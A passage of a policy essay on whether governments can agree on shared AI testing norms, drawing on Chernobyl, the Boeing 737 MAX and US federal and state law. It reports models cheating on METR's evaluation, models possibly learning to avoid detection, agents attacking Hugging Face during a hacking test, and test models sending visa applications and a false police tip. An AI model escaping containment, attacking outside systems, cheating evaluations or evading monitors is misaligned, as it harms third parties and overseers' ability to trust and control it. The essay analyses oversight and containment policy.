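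Astra was the first model to reach Critical, OpenAI's higher threshold for hacking. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the same hacking ability would not have crossed any formal threshold. The two companies' lower thresholds for AI research are hard to rank, because a model might be an excellent assistant to every researcher without being able to replace a junior one. Each is also defined relative to the company's own staff, whose work a foreign inspector would struggle to judge.

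The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some companies' frameworks prescribe particular safeguards, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains after the developer adds its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Critical level requires safeguards even when only the company's own staff use the model.

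All of these thresholds describe real-world effects, so each company has to decide which tests and scores count as evidence of those effects. Even one company's scores may not be comparable over time. OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change, and that readers should generally not compare scores across its system cards.

Governments could avoid some of this with relative assessments, which use the same tests and setups for a new model and an older one they had agreed was acceptable. But these assessments would mainly help clear models behind the frontier.

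### Rules about procedure

Supporters of a norm reply that an agreement could specify who tests, what access they get, how long they have and what they must disclose, without mentioning scores. It could leave the choice of tests to people who can change it. For example, it could give an outside team six weeks with the finished model and with a version whose safeguards the developer has removed. The team would record every run and publish its results, setup and uncertainty. Governments can check most of these requirements without agreeing on how much hacking ability is too much.

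The Network's members already accept some of the principles behind such rules. According to UK AISI, they agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and should report how they elicited the model's abilities in each test. A duty to correct mistakes would also be useful. Within a month of publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test and expanded its account of what its alignment tests could not show.

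METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that good access can be useful even when measurement fails. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR couldn't produce a reliable time horizon, but it could describe the cheating and explain why its three estimates disagreed. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on confidential information, a weakness that a procedural rule could fix. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

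Sceptics answer that testers can follow every step of a procedure without learning anything. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If it catches only 30 per cent, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent. The testers could have had the same six weeks and the same access in both cases, so identical certificates could be issued after tests that differ greatly in how many dangerous models they catch, as could also happen under the Common Criteria.

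METR was partly reassured by finding overt misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. It says that a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether they have, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. This strengthens the case for embedded evaluators. It also means that if a norm gave testers only shallow access, they could report less misbehaviour even as the danger grew.

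An agreement could meet part of this objection by requiring testers to show what their methods can catch. Before testing a new model, they could examine several others, some of which a separate team had given a dangerous ability or a hidden fault, without being told which. They would then publish how many they identified correctly. A low success rate would give other governments good reason to reject the testers' clean result on the new model, but a high one would be only mildly reassuring, because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

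## Whether accidents and laws make a norm last

Imperfect tests will sometimes pass a dangerous model. A serious accident could then convince governments of a danger they had doubted and make voters demand action, but it might not produce the norm that many people expect. After the Chernobyl disaster and two crashes of Boeing airliners, governments agreed quickly on some matters and slowly or not at all on others.

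### Chernobyl: five months and eight years

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced nothing for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout and Sweden asked for an explanation. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. The first requires a country to tell others promptly about an accident that may send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border. The second sets out how countries ask for help and provide it.

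Negotiators worked quickly partly because they could take much of the text from voluntary guidelines on both subjects, which IAEA experts had written after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The duties also required little of governments, and any country could be downwind of the next accident. Governments excluded accidents with nuclear weapons from the duty to report, although they may report them voluntarily.

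Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with preventing accidents, until June 1994. Members must have a nuclear regulator, report on their safety measures, and answer questions from other members at regular meetings. The convention provides for no inspections or penalties. A member that cannot make an old reactor safe should close it as soon as practically possible, but may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when setting the date. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000, and Ukraine agreed to close it only after Western governments promised money.

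The collapse of the Soviet Union also slowed and changed the negotiations, so governments' reluctance explains only part of the eight years. But the 2011 accident at Fukushima had a similar result. Switzerland proposed adding stricter design requirements to the convention, but members could not agree, and in 2015 they adopted a declaration with no legal force instead. In both cases governments were more willing to share information than to accept duties that might force them to close a power station.

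Even the duty to share information depends on whether others can detect a breach. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which researchers traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was the source. A developer could more easily conceal an AI accident, because no foreign station would detect it.

### How aviation regulators kept mutual acceptance

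When a manufacturer designs a new airliner, the regulator in its home country examines the design and issues a type certificate. Foreign regulators then validate the certificate. Under bilateral agreements, such as the one between the United States and the European Union, they examine mainly the new or especially important features and rely on the home regulator for the rest. The system is based on the Chicago Convention of 1944, which sets common minimum standards and requires countries to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the certificates meet those standards.

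The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down because of one faulty sensor. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

| Regulator | Grounded the aircraft | Allowed it back | What it did itself |
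|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021, with airline flights from January 2023 | Its own review of the changes |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 | A wide review of the design and its own test flights |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 | Its own review and test flights |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 | The main review of Boeing's repairs |

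Foreign regulators normally follow the FAA on an American aircraft, but this time they acted first and the FAA followed. Europe and Canada also let pilots silence a false stall warning that had distracted the crews, although the FAA had not. Brazil, by contrast, accepted the aircraft about a week after the FAA did. All of these regulators kept mutual acceptance and still relied on most of the FAA's work, though the Europeans looked more closely at Boeing's later designs.

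A calculation shows why a regulator might withdraw its trust from one aircraft but not from the whole system. Suppose a full review costs the regulator 100 and would catch any flaw, and a flaw that the FAA missed would cost the regulator's country 10,000. The review is worth doing if the chance of a missed flaw is above 1 per cent. If the crashes raise that estimate to 3 per cent for the 737 MAX but leave it at 0.5 per cent for other aircraft, the regulator reviews the MAX and accepts the others.

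Mutual dependence also protected the system. Europe's Airbus needs American approval as much as Boeing needs European approval, and no regulator has enough staff to examine every foreign design from the beginning. Members could also see what had gone wrong. Under the Chicago Convention's rules, Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the crashes on their territory. Experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's, reviewed the FAA's work and found that the agency had not understood the new software well enough to judge it independently. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the Boeing employees who do certification work.

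AI testing has little of this protection. The four leading developers are all American, so the United States needs other countries' approval for its models but has few foreign frontier models to approve in return. An agreement on AI tests could still copy the right to review a product again when a country has good reason to doubt the first result. It would also need an agreed way to investigate failures. METR's investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR also relied on a model from the same family as the attackers.

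### Accidents during tests

That attack happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. About 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open models that was not part of the test. The model involved had not been released. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached outside organisations during evaluations.

Other incidents did not involve hacking. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model being tested submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. An Anthropic model also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. These accidents did far less damage than Chernobyl or the Boeing crashes, so they can't show how governments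 would respond to an AI disaster.

A testing norm has to cover containment, meaning the measures that keep a model inside its test. Evaluators may have to remove a model's safeguards to elicit its full capabilities, so a model that escapes from a test can be more dangerous than the version customers use. But strict isolation may hide what a model could do with internet access.

More testing also gives models more chances to escape. Suppose four countries each test the same ten models every year for hacking ability, and in each test the model has a one-in-200 chance of reaching an outside system. The chance of at least one escape a year is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the countries accept each other's results and test each model only once, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Mutual acceptance reduces the risk of escape as well as the cost of testing, although a single team is more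 likely to miss a dangerous ability than four teams are.

A rule on containment could require evaluators to check that the model is isolated before a test begins, watch it while it runs, and be able to stop it. They would also need to examine more than the final score, because an agent may book the right flight and still make a serious mistake in the process, as the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor points out in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Smaller institutes might struggle to meet such a rule. Those that could not would depend on results they had no part in producing, unless the agreement let them send staff to a better-equipped institute.

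### What changed after the accidents

Governments turned first to incident reporting, as they had after Chernobyl. On 9 October the White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said companies must disclose and correct incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September but contacted the State Department only on 8 October. In September the United States had also proposed the channel with China for reporting serious incidents, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

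Any reporting duty depends on the definition of an incident. The World Internet Conference counts an event as an AI incident only if it has consequences, such as injury, disruption or loss of property. If a model escaped but did no harm, the escape would then be a near miss, though regulators could learn as much from it as from an incident.

Congress has been slower. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not apply to the accident that prompted it. The bill was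 still in committee in late November.

A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containment. Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December. Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill, which would require developers to test their models and have independent evaluators assess them. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let a federal judge suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a loss of control. Even without such a law, the administration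 forced Anthropic in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

The accidents may have more effect through elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the new Congress will face a president who has rejected any slowdown. So far, the American response to the accidents consists mainly of voluntary promises, including the White House accord, and a demand for reports with no stated penalty for failing to comply.

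### What survived a change of government

A norm also has to last under leaders who did not adopt it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, so the duty lasted less than fifteen months.

Three weeks later, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't cover national security enough. The refusals are weak evidence about either government's position on testing, since the declaration concerned inclusive and sustainable AI and did not require testing, and both governments continued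 to test models.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and told it to work on security and help industry develop voluntary standards. The institute kept its access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the US remained a member of the Network. NIST credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, when the institute still had its old name, so the new administration has claimed part of its predecessor's work as its own.

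The institute has grown weaker since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. This might bring the centre more money and influence, but foreign governments would have less reason to treat its findings as independent. A norm can therefore weaken considerably even if no country leaves the body that supports it.

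Meanwhile, the federal government has moved some testing to the security agencies. Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), asks officials to design a scheme in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences. The National Security Agency sets a secret threshold for hacking ability and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's errors. Foreign regulators could not see the threshold either, so they could not rely on it.

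### Duties in state law

Three American states have gone further than the federal government by putting duties into law, which a new governor or president can't cancel by order.

| State law | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, disclose how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, report serious incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar disclosure and reporting | In force from 1 January 2027 |
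| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | In force from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws are a national standard in practice, because developers will sell the same models in these states as elsewhere. The laws also set deadlines that the White House has not. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

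The accidents cannot explain these laws. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face, and the other two states had acted in 2025. But an accident might help such laws spread, as with the reporting rules after Chernobyl, because other states now have a text to copy.

None of the three laws names a dangerous-capability test that every developer must run, or a score that a model must not exceed. The Illinois audit applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary. A firm that runs a joint business with a developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic, might not qualify as its auditor. But, as under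 the White House accord, an auditor might check only whether a developer had followed its own rules, however weak. A developer of strong open models could also escape the audit if it earned too little.

The fines are small as well. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer in the earlier example lost $48 million for each week of delay, so $3 million is less than it lost in half a day. The laws will probably influence developers more through publicity and lawyers' caution than through fear of the fines.

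California will also certify independent organisations that assess AI models, under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. The first certificates are due by January 2028. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. If other countries accepted the certificates, California would have built part of a system of mutual acceptance that the federal government has not built.

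Congress could still undo much of this. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties on audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants it to override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws.

### Whether AI arrangements are costly enough to keep

Keohane thought regimes were easier to maintain than to create because governments do most of the work at the start, when they negotiate rules, set up procedures and learn whom to trust. They also can't be sure they would agree on a replacement. He was answering scholars who expected the postwar arrangements for trade and money to collapse as the American lead shrank.

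Suppose a regime costs 100 to set up, and its members expect 150 in future benefits after running costs. If their interests shift and those benefits fall to 40, nobody would set it up today, but the members still gain by keeping it. A replacement with the same set-up cost would have to offer benefits of more than 140 before they switched. If the original regime and its replacement each cost only 5 to set up, benefits of more than 45 would be enough. But if the benefits of staying fall below zero, the money already spent is no reason to stay. Fixed exchange rates, for example, collapsed in the early 1970s although governments had worked on them for decades.

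By this reasoning, aviation certification is well protected. Regulators have built on the Chicago Convention for eight decades, and airlines, manufacturers and insurers all depend on the resulting system. The Network, by contrast, is two years old, any careful institute could reproduce its guidance, and no developer's right to sell a model depends on its work. The United States has stayed in the Network under a sceptical government, as Keohane would expect, but this is weak evidence for his argument because membership requires so little of a country.

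His argument will apply better to laws that make people invest. European rules already require developers to keep staff and records for evaluation, and the Illinois audits will require them to hire auditors. Those auditors will have a business to protect, and developers that have paid for the work will want their competitors to face the same duty. These investments could also keep outdated tests in use unless somebody has the authority to replace them. But most of the investment in the United States is still to come. If Congress overrides the state laws in 2027, it will do so before Illinois has required any audits.
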